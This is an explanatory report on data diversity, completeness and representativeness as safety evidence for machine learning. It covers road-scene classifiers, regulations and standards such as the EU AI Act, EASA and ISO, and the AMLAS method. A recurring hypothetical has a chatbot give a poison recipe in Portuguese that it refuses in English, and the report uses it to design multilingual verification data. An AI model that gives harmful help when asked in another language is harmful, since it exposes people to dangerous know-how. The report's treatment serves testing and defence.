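# Data diversity as safety evidence for machine learning

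## What does data diversity mean in a safety argument?

Data diversity is how many different kinds of item a dataset holds and how much those kinds differ. Safety engineers care about it because a machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples rather than from written rules. For instance, a training program adjusts a pedestrian-detection model until its answers fit thousands of labelled pictures, and the model may then do badly on any kind of picture missing from that set. Testing has the same weakness, since passing a thousand near-identical tests provides little more evidence than passing one.

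People who assess machine learning systems ask for data that are "diverse enough". The phrase means very little until someone specifies how the data should vary and what purpose that variety must be enough for. In safety work, the purpose depends on the harms the assessors are worried about.

One useful example is a road-scene classifier, software in a car that takes a camera image and reports whether a pedestrian is in the road ahead. Another is a chatbot, a language model to which the public can type anything. Its maker wants it to refuse requests for help with serious harm.

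### From a hazard to a dataset

A *hazard* is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a car driving towards a person whom its software has not detected. An *identified risk* is a specific way the system could cause harm, which somebody has recorded before anyone specifies the data. One example is that the classifier misses a pedestrian crossing at night in the rain, and the car does not brake. For the chatbot, an identified risk might be that it gives a user who asks in Portuguese a recipe for a poison that it would refuse to give in English.

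A *safety requirement* states what the system must do about the risk: detect 99 in every 100 pedestrians within forty metres, say, at night and in rain. A *data requirement* states, in a form that someone can check, what a dataset must contain if engineers are to build or test a system against that target. (AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sets out how to get from one to the other.)

All of this holds only within an *operational design domain*, or ODD, the stated conditions in which the system should work. Suppose the classifier's ODD is British town roads, by day and by night, in clear weather, rain or fog. Snow is outside this ODD, so the absence of snow from a dataset is not a gap, provided that something stops the car from driving itself when it snows. A chatbot's maker can list the languages, users and purposes it has in mind, but people can still type anything into the chatbot.

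A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) surveyed ways to produce such evidence for machine learning in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, using the near-synonym "assurance case". They hold that any such argument must cover data explicitly, because the data encode what the engineers want the model to do.

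A safety argument uses data both as a reason to expect good behaviour and as a check on it, and different datasets serve these two purposes. Engineers build the model from *development data*. They usually hold some examples back as an *internal test set* and check the model's score on it repeatedly during tuning, so their choices gradually adapt to that set and a good score on it becomes weak evidence. *Verification data* are a separate set that the developers never see. Ashmore and colleagues want this set to be in a form that an independent team can use, and they allow it to include examples chosen to probe a particular weakness. Machine-learning engineers call the repeated internal check "validation", but in ordinary software engineering that word means an independent judgement of whether a system meets its users' needs.

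Datasets can overlap even when they are stored separately. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020), which proposes a dataset standard for embedded systems, recommends avoiding redundancy between the validation and test sets. A verification set that covers forty streets in six kinds of weather is diverse, but if the developers trained the model on frames taken a second earlier in those same streets, the test still measures how well the model remembers its training data.

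### Diversity and the properties people confuse it with

*Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that several definitions of diversity are in use and that it is not always clear which one a paper uses. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026), a paper on collecting driving data, defines it as the degree to which samples differ in their features. In a safety case, the claim that a dataset is diverse is incomplete unless it names a *dimension of variation*, meaning one property in which inputs differ, such as weather, language or type of harm.

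The phrase "data diversity" also has an older use in fault-tolerant software. Ammann and Knight (1988) proposed in *Data diversity* that a system run one program on re-expressed versions of the same input, so that it could still work when only some of the versions trigger a fault.

People sometimes confuse diversity with several related properties. *Size* is the number of items. *Relevance* is whether the data fit the intended use. *Coverage* is the share of listed conditions, or combinations of them, that the dataset contains; "completeness" often means much the same. *Balance* is how evenly the items are spread over classes or conditions, and *representativeness* is how closely the dataset's proportions match those met in use. *Accuracy* is whether the images and labels are right.

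Any one of these can be true of a dataset while another is false. The table describes seven invented datasets for the road-scene classifier, each with 1,000 images. The classifier's ODD has six combinations of conditions, since there are two kinds of light (day, night) and three kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog).

| The 1,000 images | What holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive frames from forty seconds of one drive at noon | Size | Diversity: one street, one light, one weather |
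| Thirty German towns, day and night, in all three weathers | Diversity | Relevance: traffic keeps to the other side, and crossings look different |
| 500 by day in clear weather, rain and fog; 500 by night, all clear | Diversity in light and in weather, each taken alone | Coverage of combinations: 4 of 6, with no night rain or night fog |
| 500 with a pedestrian, all by day; 500 of empty roads, all by night | Balance in label and in light | Coverage of combinations: no pedestrian at night |
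| A random sample of real driving within the ODD | Representativeness | Balance: about 20 images of night rain, if 2% of driving happens in it |
| Equal numbers for each of the six combinations | Balance and coverage | Representativeness: about 167 images of night rain in place of 20 |
| The same equal spread, but the labellers overlooked people in dark coats | Balance and coverage | Accuracy |

The fourth dataset would be the most harmful in development. Counting the labels would show an even split, as would counting the day and night images, but a model could get every answer right by learning that a bright picture means a pedestrian. In use, it would then miss pedestrians at night, the very people the identified risk concerns.

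The fifth dataset is a faithful sample of reality but can still be poor safety evidence. Suppose that one scene in ten has a pedestrian. The 20 images of night rain then contain about two pedestrians, and a model that misses both and gets everything else right scores 99.8%. The sixth dataset provides far more evidence about night rain, but its overall score doesn't predict how often the classifier will be right on the road unless someone reweights the results to real proportions. An assessor who wants to know the accuracy both in night rain and on the road overall has to ask for both figures.

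People give too much weight to the size of a dataset. Reis and colleagues observe that ordinary scenes vastly outnumber rare or dangerous ones in driving data, so recording everything mostly adds redundant data. A chatbot's prompts can be redundant in the same way. A set of 1,000 rewordings of one question about making a bomb may be very diverse in phrasing, but it covers only one type of harm. Spreading the prompts over ten types of harm fixes that, but if every prompt is still a polite question in English, language and tone don't vary.

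### Four desiderata for a dataset

Ashmore and colleagues organise most of these properties into four "desiderata", things that a dataset in an assurance argument ought to be.

A *relevant* dataset matches the behaviour wanted in the intended operational domain. A collection of German road signs is not relevant to a system for British roads. A *complete* dataset has samples suitably distributed across the input domain, with suitable combinations of features. A set of animal pictures fails this requirement if the background is inappropriately correlated with the species, which is the same fault as in the fourth dataset in the table. A *balanced* dataset has a suitable distribution of the features it contains, which for a classifier mainly concerns the number of samples in each class. An *accurate* dataset reflects the domain without distortion from sensors, mistaken labels or faulty collection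 software.

Diversity is not on the list, but most of what people mean by it falls under completeness and some of it under balance. The distinction Ashmore and colleagues draw between those two is worth keeping. Balance is an internal property, because someone can check it by counting, without knowing anything about the world in which the system will operate. Completeness is external, because it compares the dataset with that world. Diversity is partly internal and partly external. A program can count how many kinds of item a dataset holds, but judging whether those are the kinds that matter requires knowledge of the world.

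The external comparison is hard, and their account of it shows why. They begin with the input space $I$, everything the model can accept. For greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 possible values per pixel, $I$ contains $256^{65{,}536}$ images, nearly all of them meaningless speckle. Within it they mark out three smaller spaces:

- $O \subset I$, the operational space: inputs that the model may expect in its intended domain.
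- $F \subset I$, the failure space: inputs that arrive when some other part of the system has broken.
- $A \subset I$, the adversarial space: inputs from somebody attacking the model.

A fly on the camera lens belongs in $O$ because flies are part of the environment, whereas a cracked lens belongs in $F$. A dataset can cover one space well and contain nothing from another, so anyone claiming completeness needs to say which space they mean. Even then, nobody has a settled way to check the claim. In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues expected $O$ to be a much lower-dimensional surface inside $I$, and they listed measuring completeness with respect to the operational domain as an open challenge. The difficulty comes from the size of the space, which has not shrunk since then.

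The scheme has to be adapted somewhat for a chatbot. Its ordinary users include people who try to extract harmful answers, so much of $A$ lies inside $O$, and a set of test prompts drawn only from well-meaning users would be incomplete for both.

In *Sufficiency of training data*, guidance for the University of York, Ashmore and the same two colleagues apply the desiderata to both kinds of evidence, training data and verification data. They tell engineers to produce the training data first and then generate the verification data independently.

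### Diversity in ISO/IEC 5259-2

The nearest thing to an official vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, the two main bodies for worldwide technical standards. The second part of their *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), ISO/IEC 5259-2, covers data quality measures. A 2008 standard of theirs lists fifteen characteristics of good data, including accuracy and completeness. Natale (2024), in *Data and Dataset Quality for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, explains that the new standard adds nine for datasets: auditability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, identifiability, relevance, representativeness, similarity and timeliness. Diversity, balance and representativeness therefore each have their own clause and measures.

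In the model behind the list, a *characteristic* is a category of quality, such as diversity, a *measure* assigns it a value, and a *requirement* states the property that the data must have for a given use, together with an acceptance criterion. In the final draft of July 2024, ISO/IEC leaves the organisation to select the characteristics and measures for its own task. A diversity score reported under the standard is therefore incomplete without a threshold and the reason for it.

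Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, sort the standard's measures by what is needed to compute them. Diversity has four measures. A program can compute two of them, *label richness* and *relative label abundance*, from the dataset alone. The other two, *component richness* and *category size diversity*, need expert judgement. The terms recall ecology, where richness is the number of species in a sample and relative abundance is each species' share. If the standard uses them in that way, label richness is the number of distinct labels, and relative label abundance is close to what most people would call balance. Jung and colleagues list six measures of balance itself, all for images (they cover brightness, resolution, the number of images per category, and the boxes that annotators draw round objects). Natale names another from the standard,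 "label proportion balance", which their list leaves out. Representativeness has a single ratio, and it needs an expert, which makes sense because no dataset describes the population it should resemble.

Jung and colleagues say that practitioners hardly use the ISO metrics because the standards leave open how to implement them. To close that gap, they wrote a software library with 20 metrics for accuracy, completeness, consistency, currentness and timeliness, but none for diversity.

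The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), a government initiative, covers the same characteristics in its freely available *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026). Section 4.3.5 defines a diverse dataset as one that includes a wide range of perspectives, scenarios and variations. Its examples of failure are datasets that exclude minority dialects, are homogeneous despite a multilingual setting, or ignore varied environmental factors. The guidebook lists similarity separately, to cover datasets with too many near-duplicates. A representative dataset reflects the conditions that the model will meet. Japan AISI warns that representativeness can differ from balance because real-world data are not always evenly distributed.

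The entries still overlap. Japan AISI defines balance as representing all relevant categories "proportionally", which sounds like representativeness, and it lists "ignoring rare but critical conditions" as a failure of representativeness. On a strict reading, that is backwards. The random sample in the table was faithful to reality because it held only 20 images of night rain, and the objection to it is that the risk received too few test cases. This confusion matters in practice because Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as summarized by Jung and colleagues, requires data that are "sufficiently representative", and two people can agree on that word but want quite different datasets.

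### Inputs, sources and labellers

Besides the diversity of the inputs themselves, an assessor may ask about the diversity of their sources. A thousand images can span every street and weather in the ODD and still come from one model of camera, mounted at one height. In that case, nobody knows whether the classifier works with another camera setup. Japan AISI gives "all measurements from the same equipment" as an example of excessive similarity. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024), a systematic review, lists variety in the people measured separately from variety of data sources. It classes both as parts of representativeness, whereas ISO/IEC treats diversity as separate from representativeness. For the chatbot, 1,000 test prompts written by another language model come from one source, however many topics they cover, and may share that model's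 typical phrasing.

Diversity can also refer to the people who label the data. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Labellers will disagree, and Ashmore and colleagues list keeping them consistent as another open challenge. For the classifier, the sensible remedy is a written rule. Once the rule exists, more agreement is better, and labellers with different backgrounds help mainly by catching one another's mistakes.

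The chatbot's data is harder to label. Somebody has to decide whether a reply about safe doses of a painkiller is helpful or dangerous, and a nurse and the parent of a teenager may disagree without either making an error. If all the labellers have a similar background, they may agree closely and still miss a harm that other people would have noticed immediately. High agreement among labellers is therefore good evidence of accuracy only when the safety case also records who they were.

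## Which standards and laws require it?

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to use diverse data, but it doesn't apply until December 2027. Everything else is a voluntary code, a standard, a draft rule or published guidance. Companies follow these because a customer's contract requires it or a regulator expects it. Few of these texts use the word "diversity". The more common terms are "complete" and "representative", and their meanings vary from text to text.

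### Article 10 of the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on the *provider* of a "high-risk" system, roughly the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, or because it is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

Article 10(3) requires the provider's training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Article 10(4) adds that the data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. A CV-ranking tool for Portugal trained only on Brazilian CVs would probably breach that paragraph, even though both countries speak Portuguese.

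"Sufficiently" sets a standard for the dataset itself, so a provider whose dataset is unrepresentative has not complied, however hard it tried. "To the best extent possible" takes effort into account, so a gap that nobody could reasonably have filled may be excusable. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had neither qualifier and required data to be representative, free of errors and complete, which no real dataset could have been. The final wording is achievable, but providers and assessors can still disagree about whether a dataset meets it.

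Article 10(3) also allows a provider to meet these standards with a combination of datasets instead of with each one. This is risky in a safety case. If the training set has plenty of images of night rain and the verification set has none, the two together cover night rain, but nobody has tested the system in it.

The road-scene classifier is not directly subject to Article 10 of the AI Act because cars, like aircraft, have their own EU safety laws. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws. The chatbot is not automatically high-risk, but a company that turns it into a tool for ranking job applicants would have to comply with Article 10.

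These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The European Commission (2025) proposed a delay in its "Omnibus" amendments, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

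The late documents are *harmonised standards*. Once the EU publishes the reference of such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. When the Commission proposed the delay, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were drafting one on the quality and governance of datasets, prEN 18284. Until such a standard is available, providers have to work out for themselves what "sufficiently representative" means for their systems.

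### Evaluations of general-purpose models

The AI Act covers the model behind the chatbot separately. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. These providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods and carry out adversarial testing, which means trying to make it misbehave. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking them since August 2026.

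The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Signing is voluntary, and providers can use the code to demonstrate compliance. Signatories commit to assessing four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks of their own model.

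The code sets a minimum list of harms, whereas most of the other instruments leave the list to the developer. It also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, and for evaluations with *external validity*, meaning that their results predict behaviour outside the test. External validity is close to representativeness, since a test made up entirely of polite English questions predicts little about responses to abusive ones in Portuguese. But the code does not set a number of prompts or languages for any of the four risks, so a signatory has to defend its own choice.

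### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

For the road-scene classifier, the closest match is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO issued in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary standard that ISO can issue more quickly than a full one. ISO/PAS 8800 isn't a law, so carmakers and their suppliers adopt it by choice or write it into contracts, alongside older standards such as ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any component breaking.

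*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine dataset safety properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Diversity is not among them, but completeness includes most of what diversity would require. A complete dataset covers the defined input space, the safety-critical scenarios and the plausible disturbances of the data. A dataset with no night images is incomplete if the car will drive at night, and so is one with very few images of obstacles close to the car.

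*Independence* concerns the relation between datasets. A company violates it by splitting neighbouring video frames between training and test data, or by collecting all its data on the same streets in the same weather. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on software that builds a map as the car drives. The training and test portions of two widely used driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, often cover the same places. When researchers separated the portions by location, the software's performance dropped significantly.

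ISO/PAS 8800 also sets out a lifecycle for the dataset, from requirements through design and implementation to verification, validation and maintenance. Verification checks the dataset against its written specification, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose in realistic conditions. A dataset can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, the specification left out rain at night. Abbaspour and colleagues also recommend safety analysis during the earlier phases, so that engineers can add data requirements as they find gaps.

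Engineers don't get a figure for how much of each condition is enough. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip-maker Qualcomm describe existing standards as high-level guidance and present converting the nine properties into measurable requirements as their own contribution.

### Aviation

The most detailed regulatory text on the subject comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and their systems in the EU. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of a Concept Paper on machine learning, which is guidance for companies seeking approval ("applicants") and sets *objectives* for them to meet. Several of these objectives concern data, and they build on one another.

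Under Objective DA-03, the applicant first defines every ODD parameter that describes the machine-learning component's operating conditions and traces each one to those of the wider system. For a camera, the parameters would include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. EASA also allows a component's ODD to be narrower than the system's, so a company whose model does badly in heavy rain can exclude heavy rain from the component's ODD instead of collecting more images of it. The rest of the system must then handle heavy rain safely.

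Under objective DA-04, the applicant specifies data quality requirements for training, testing and verification. These must address completeness, representativeness and the degree of independence between the datasets. Under objective DM-01, the applicant then collects data that match the ODD and satisfy those requirements. If the data still include too few examples of some conditions, EASA accepts altered copies of existing images or synthetic images as a supplement. This fills only some gaps, since rotating an image of a clear noon sky, for example, does not produce an image of fog.

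EASA expects subject-matter experts to review the list of parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another. The completeness of the data depends on that review, because a condition missing from the ODD will also be missing from the data requirements. EASA uses the word "diversity" in one note, where it says that representativeness should, where relevant, take account of diversity among the end users, such as their accents in a speech system.

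The requirements are stricter where a failure could do more harm. For highly critical components, EASA expects a strict separation of training, validation and test data. For less critical ones, it suggests that an "acceptable ratio" of shared data might be tolerable, but it doesn't say what the ratio is.

The Concept Paper is not a regulation, but EASA is now writing one. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA explains that the notice responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 10's data requirements will therefore reach aircraft indirectly, through EASA's rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) described a three-month consultation, with a second notice planned for 2026 to connect the general rules to existing aviation law.

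According to EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations will have to define the conditions in which each AI system will work and make sure that all their datasets, from training to testing, reflect those conditions accurately. EASA also proposes to forbid systems from learning in service. This would keep dataset evidence valid for longer, since a model that kept learning would soon depend on data that no assessor had examined.

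In June 2026, EASA released a Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to systems with more autonomy and to other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still presented both the notice and the new issue as proposals. It also suggested questions regulators could ask applicants, including how they selected and labelled their datasets and whether the data are representative, but it did not suggest what proportion of conditions the data should cover.

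### What MLEAP found about checking completeness

EASA knew that its objectives would be difficult to check, so it commissioned a two-year research project to look for methods. The final report is *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) by the MLEAP Consortium, which consisted of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

They identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and surveyed more than 80 references for ways to assess them. They tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions in several accents, including French and Chinese; spotting damage in photographs of aircraft; and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

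Most of the methods were designed for other purposes, so they gave little direct, quantifiable information about completeness or representativeness. The consortium had hoped to measure the influencing factors one at a time, but no tool isolated even a subset of them. The experiments on numerical representations of speech gave no helpful results. The consortium concluded that every method needs "rigorous expert analysis" and that none is good enough to use alone. However, it dismissed few of the methods outright and found the overall results encouraging.

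They recommend that engineers use the ODD to decide in advance what the dataset should contain, then use the trained model's mistakes to find where the data are still weak. For the road-scene classifier, engineers would list night rain from the ODD before collecting any images, but would find out only after training that the model also performs poorly on pedestrians carrying umbrellas. A company therefore can't determine before training whether its data are sufficient, because some of the evidence comes from the trained model.

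An earlier presentation from the project, on the website of EASA (2023), notes a trade-off between representativeness and diversity, the same conflict that arises with rare night rain. The final report gives performance targets, such as 10% word errors for the speech system and 95% accuracy for the damage detector, but it doesn't specify how many accents or kinds of dent an applicant's data should include.

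Two years later, there were still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods an applicant should use to meet EASA's objectives, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center.

### AIST and the conflict over rare cases

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body, addresses the trade-off more directly in its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (third English edition, 2023), which treats "coverage of datasets" and "uniformity of datasets" as separate quality characteristics. Coverage means that every case on the developers' list has enough data, with no large gaps within the case. Uniformity means that the cases appear about as often as they do in real use. The word "uniformity" is misleading here, because a dataset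 with equal numbers of every case would generally not be uniform in AIST's sense.

Uniformity and coverage conflict whenever a dangerous case is rare. For example, a random sample of driving images has good uniformity but poor coverage because it contains few pictures of night rain. Under AIST's approach, a developer who wants to avoid a particular risk needs enough examples of the cases that carry it, while one who wants good average performance needs cases in realistic proportions.

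The requirements also become stricter as the safety risk increases. The developer first decides how safe the machine-learning component needs to be, then uses that to set a level for each characteristic of the data. At the lowest level for coverage, the developer tries to avoid biased sources and checks that each listed case has sufficient data. At the middle level, the developer also estimates how often each case occurs and compares the estimate with the dataset. The highest level also requires some indicator of the variety within each case. For uniformity, the safety-related levels include an explicit check that the risk cases have enough data. At every level, the developer decides how much data is enough.

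AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* is not legally binding anywhere, and AIST states that even its "normative" provisions apply only to those who adopt them. The fourth edition, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), was published in Japanese that December and is also voluntary. In August 2026, the guideline's web page still listed the English translation as "to be published", so readers who don't know Japanese have to rely on the third edition.

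### The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of safety engineers, publishes *Data Safety Guidance* (version 4.0, 2026), which covers any data on which safety depends, from nautical charts to the images that train a tumour detector. It lists 24 properties of data, including completeness and "Goldilocks", which means having neither too much data nor too little. Diversity and balance are not on the list, perhaps because they make little sense for most of the data it covers, such as nautical charts.

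The procedure is more useful for machine learning. Anyone claiming conformance must link each risk to particular data and to the property whose loss would be dangerous. They must also consider the effect of missing or hidden data, identify any requirement that the data only partly meet, and justify the shortfall. A data safety assurance level then determines how rigorous the evidence must be. A team applying this to the classifier would have to record the shortage of night-rain images and explain why the system is acceptable anyway, which is more informative than declaring the dataset complete.

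SCSC intends the guidance as a supplement. Where a sector's own standard has data objectives, those normally take precedence.

### Medicine

Medical device regulators can be specific about who should be in the data because each device is intended for particular patients. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice. The third is that clinical studies and datasets should represent the intended patients, with characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity sufficiently represented in a sample of adequate size. The fourth is that training and test data should be independent, with attention to any patients, equipment or clinical sites they might share. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate, issued its own version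 in January 2025.

That same month, the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what manufacturers should submit for devices that use AI. It recommends that they describe where their data came from, compare the people in the data with the intended patients, and report performance for relevant subgroups as well as overall. Subgroup results matter because a skin-cancer detector can be accurate overall but do badly on dark skin. FDA guidance is not binding, even in final form, but the FDA decides whether many devices may be sold, so a manufacturer that ignores its advice should expect to explain why. Neither the principles nor the draft sets a general minimum share for any group of patients.

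### Does any of them set a threshold?

None of these instruments contains a general figure for how diverse, complete or representative a dataset has to be. The AI Act has a computing threshold that helps decide which models carry systemic risk, and MLEAP had accuracy targets for its aviation tasks, but each instrument leaves the developer to choose and defend a quantity for the data. Even ISO/IEC 5259-2, the data quality standard that includes measures of diversity, leaves the developer to set the acceptance criteria.

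A fixed minimum of, say, 1,000 images per condition would be far too many for some conditions and too few for others. A developer could also easily meet it with consecutive frames from one street. Japan AISI says more generally that a single, uniform standard is rarely sufficient, because organisations and sectors manage data quality differently and the data change over an AI system's life cycle.

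One company might collect 50 scenes of night rain and another 5,000, and both could call their data sufficiently representative without contradicting any of these texts. An assessor who thinks 50 is too few can't cite a clause and has to argue from the risk itself. EASA, AIST and SCSC reduce this problem by requiring more rigour when more is at stake. But the extra rigour is mostly stricter separation, more analysis and better records, and a company can do all of that carefully with too little data.

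The table gives the position in October 2026.

| Instrument | Who has to follow it | What it requires of data | How much is enough | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU | Relevant, representative, complete, suited to the setting | "Sufficiently"; "to the best extent possible" | In force; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Model providers who sign it | Tests for four named risks and any others found, with external validity | Provider justifies | Published July 2025; voluntary |
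| ISO/PAS 8800 | Vehicle companies that adopt it | Nine properties, including completeness and independence | Developer's own requirements | Published December 2024; voluntary |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Applicants for aviation approval, as guidance | Completeness and representativeness within the ODD; independent datasets | Applicant's requirements, with expert review | Published March 2024; Issue 03 proposed June 2026 |
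| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Nobody yet | Data that represent operating conditions | Applicant would justify | Proposal of November 2025 |
| AIST guideline | Companies that adopt it | Coverage and uniformity, at rising levels | Developer judges each case | Fourth edition in Japanese, third in English; voluntary |
| SCSC guidance | Organisations that claim conformance | Each risk linked to data and a property; gaps assessed | Rigour in proportion to risk | Version 4.0, February 2026; voluntary |
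| IMDRF principles | Nobody directly; regulators and manufacturers use them | Data that represent the intended patients; independent test data | "Sufficient" representation, "adequate" sample | Published January 2025 |
| FDA draft guidance | Manufacturers seeking US approval, as advice | Comparison with intended patients; subgroup results | Manufacturer justifies | Draft issued January 2025 |

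## How does an identified risk become a data requirement?

To turn an identified risk into a data requirement, engineers state what the whole system must do about the risk, then what the machine-learning model must do, then which properties of the input could stop the model from doing it, and finally what the dataset must contain. AMLAS, the University of York's method, puts these steps in order and requires a written record of each. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, and the first three lead from the hazard to the dataset.

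### From a missed stop sign to a dataset

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a car that has to recognise stop signs. The hazard is that the car misses a sign, fails to stop and hits something. AMLAS takes as given the results of an earlier safety analysis of the whole vehicle. Engineers then require the object-detection component to detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign.

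Those figures depend on the rest of the car. Each sign appears in many frames, so the car can tolerate some misses by the detector, and the distance must leave enough room to brake comfortably. The requirement isn't specific to machine learning yet, so a conventional program would have to meet it too.

In the second stage, engineers translate this into requirements for the model. AMLAS calls for at least one on performance and one on robustness. For performance, Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard measure combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it places them. For robustness, the model must keep that score as conditions change, so the engineers have to list the conditions. Paterson and colleagues use six dimensions of variation: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how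 much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged. Each has a few levels, such as none, low, medium and high for rain.

In the third stage, the main data requirement follows almost automatically, because the dataset must "represent each viable combination of features" on the list. Rain is in the dataset because it can hide a stop sign, and a car that misses the sign may crash. If an assessor asks why there is no snow, the engineers have to defend leaving it off the list, which is much more useful than debating whether the data are "diverse enough".

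AMLAS also requires three documents about the data. A *data requirements justification report* explains why data that met the requirements would make a safe enough model possible. A *data generation log* records decisions about collecting, processing and adding to the data. *Validation results* show whether the finished datasets meet the requirements, with a justification for any gaps.

The *data argument pattern* is a template that turns these documents into part of the safety case. Its top claim is that the data are sufficient, which is supported by the claims that the team chose the right requirements and that the data meet them. The justification report is the evidence for the first supporting claim. The second is divided into relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, each with its own validation results. Validation should catch too little heavy rain in the stop-sign dataset, but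 if snow was wrongly left off the list of requirements, only a review of the requirements can find the omission. Hawkins and colleagues claim only that the data must make a safe model possible, not that data can guarantee one.

In the stop-sign example, validation finds too few images of heavy rain, and the engineers add synthetic ones. It also finds too few images of certain wildlife warning signs, which breaks a requirement for equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code. The engineers merge the wildlife signs into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs, which evens out the counts without adding any images of wildlife signs. This may be harmless if the car should react to all wildlife signs in the same way, but the engineers ought to record that. Paterson and colleagues give no risk for the requirement, and it is hard to see how equal numbers of every sign would help a car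 notice stop signs. The requirement looks more like general good practice.

AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use, but its steps also suit the chatbot. The risk there was that it would give a poison recipe in Portuguese that it refuses to give in English. The system must not help users poison people, so the model must refuse such requests equally reliably in both languages. Language therefore becomes a dimension of variation, and the verification data must contain a Portuguese counterpart for every English request about poison, a requirement that adding more English prompts would not help meet.

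### A pedestrian crossing and an unsuitable dataset

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) applied an earlier version of the York process to a public dataset. Their imaginary self-driving car, "Ego", drives on British roads in daylight and variable weather. The top requirement is "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing."

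They translate this into a requirement to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away, and to place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. The 50 metres is supposed to be the distance in which the car can stop comfortably from 60 km/h if it loses 20 km/h every second. At that rate, though, the car would stop in three seconds and travel only 25 metres. The longer distance may include a margin, but they don't mention one. The figure affects the data because they also require images of pedestrians at every distance the car's decisions depend on. Overestimating the stopping distance is safe, but underestimating it would have left the most distant pedestrians out of the dataset, and checking the images against the requirements would not have revealed the mistake.

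The car must cope with every situation in its operational design domain, so the data must include a range of weather, lighting and pedestrians. It must also cope with worn parts, so the data must include images that show the effects of known failures, such as a scratched lens. Each labelled box must contain the whole pedestrian, because a box that leaves out an arm could make a badly placed detection look accurate. But the box must be no more than 10% too large in any dimension, or the car would treat empty road as occupied.

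Gauerhof and colleagues then compared these requirements with JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. JAAD has rain, snow, children and a man pushing a buggy. It has no fog, no running pedestrians, nobody with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket, no people with disabilities, and none of the signal-controlled "pelican" crossings common in Britain. They also found that it lacked people of different skin colours. Most of the pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres.

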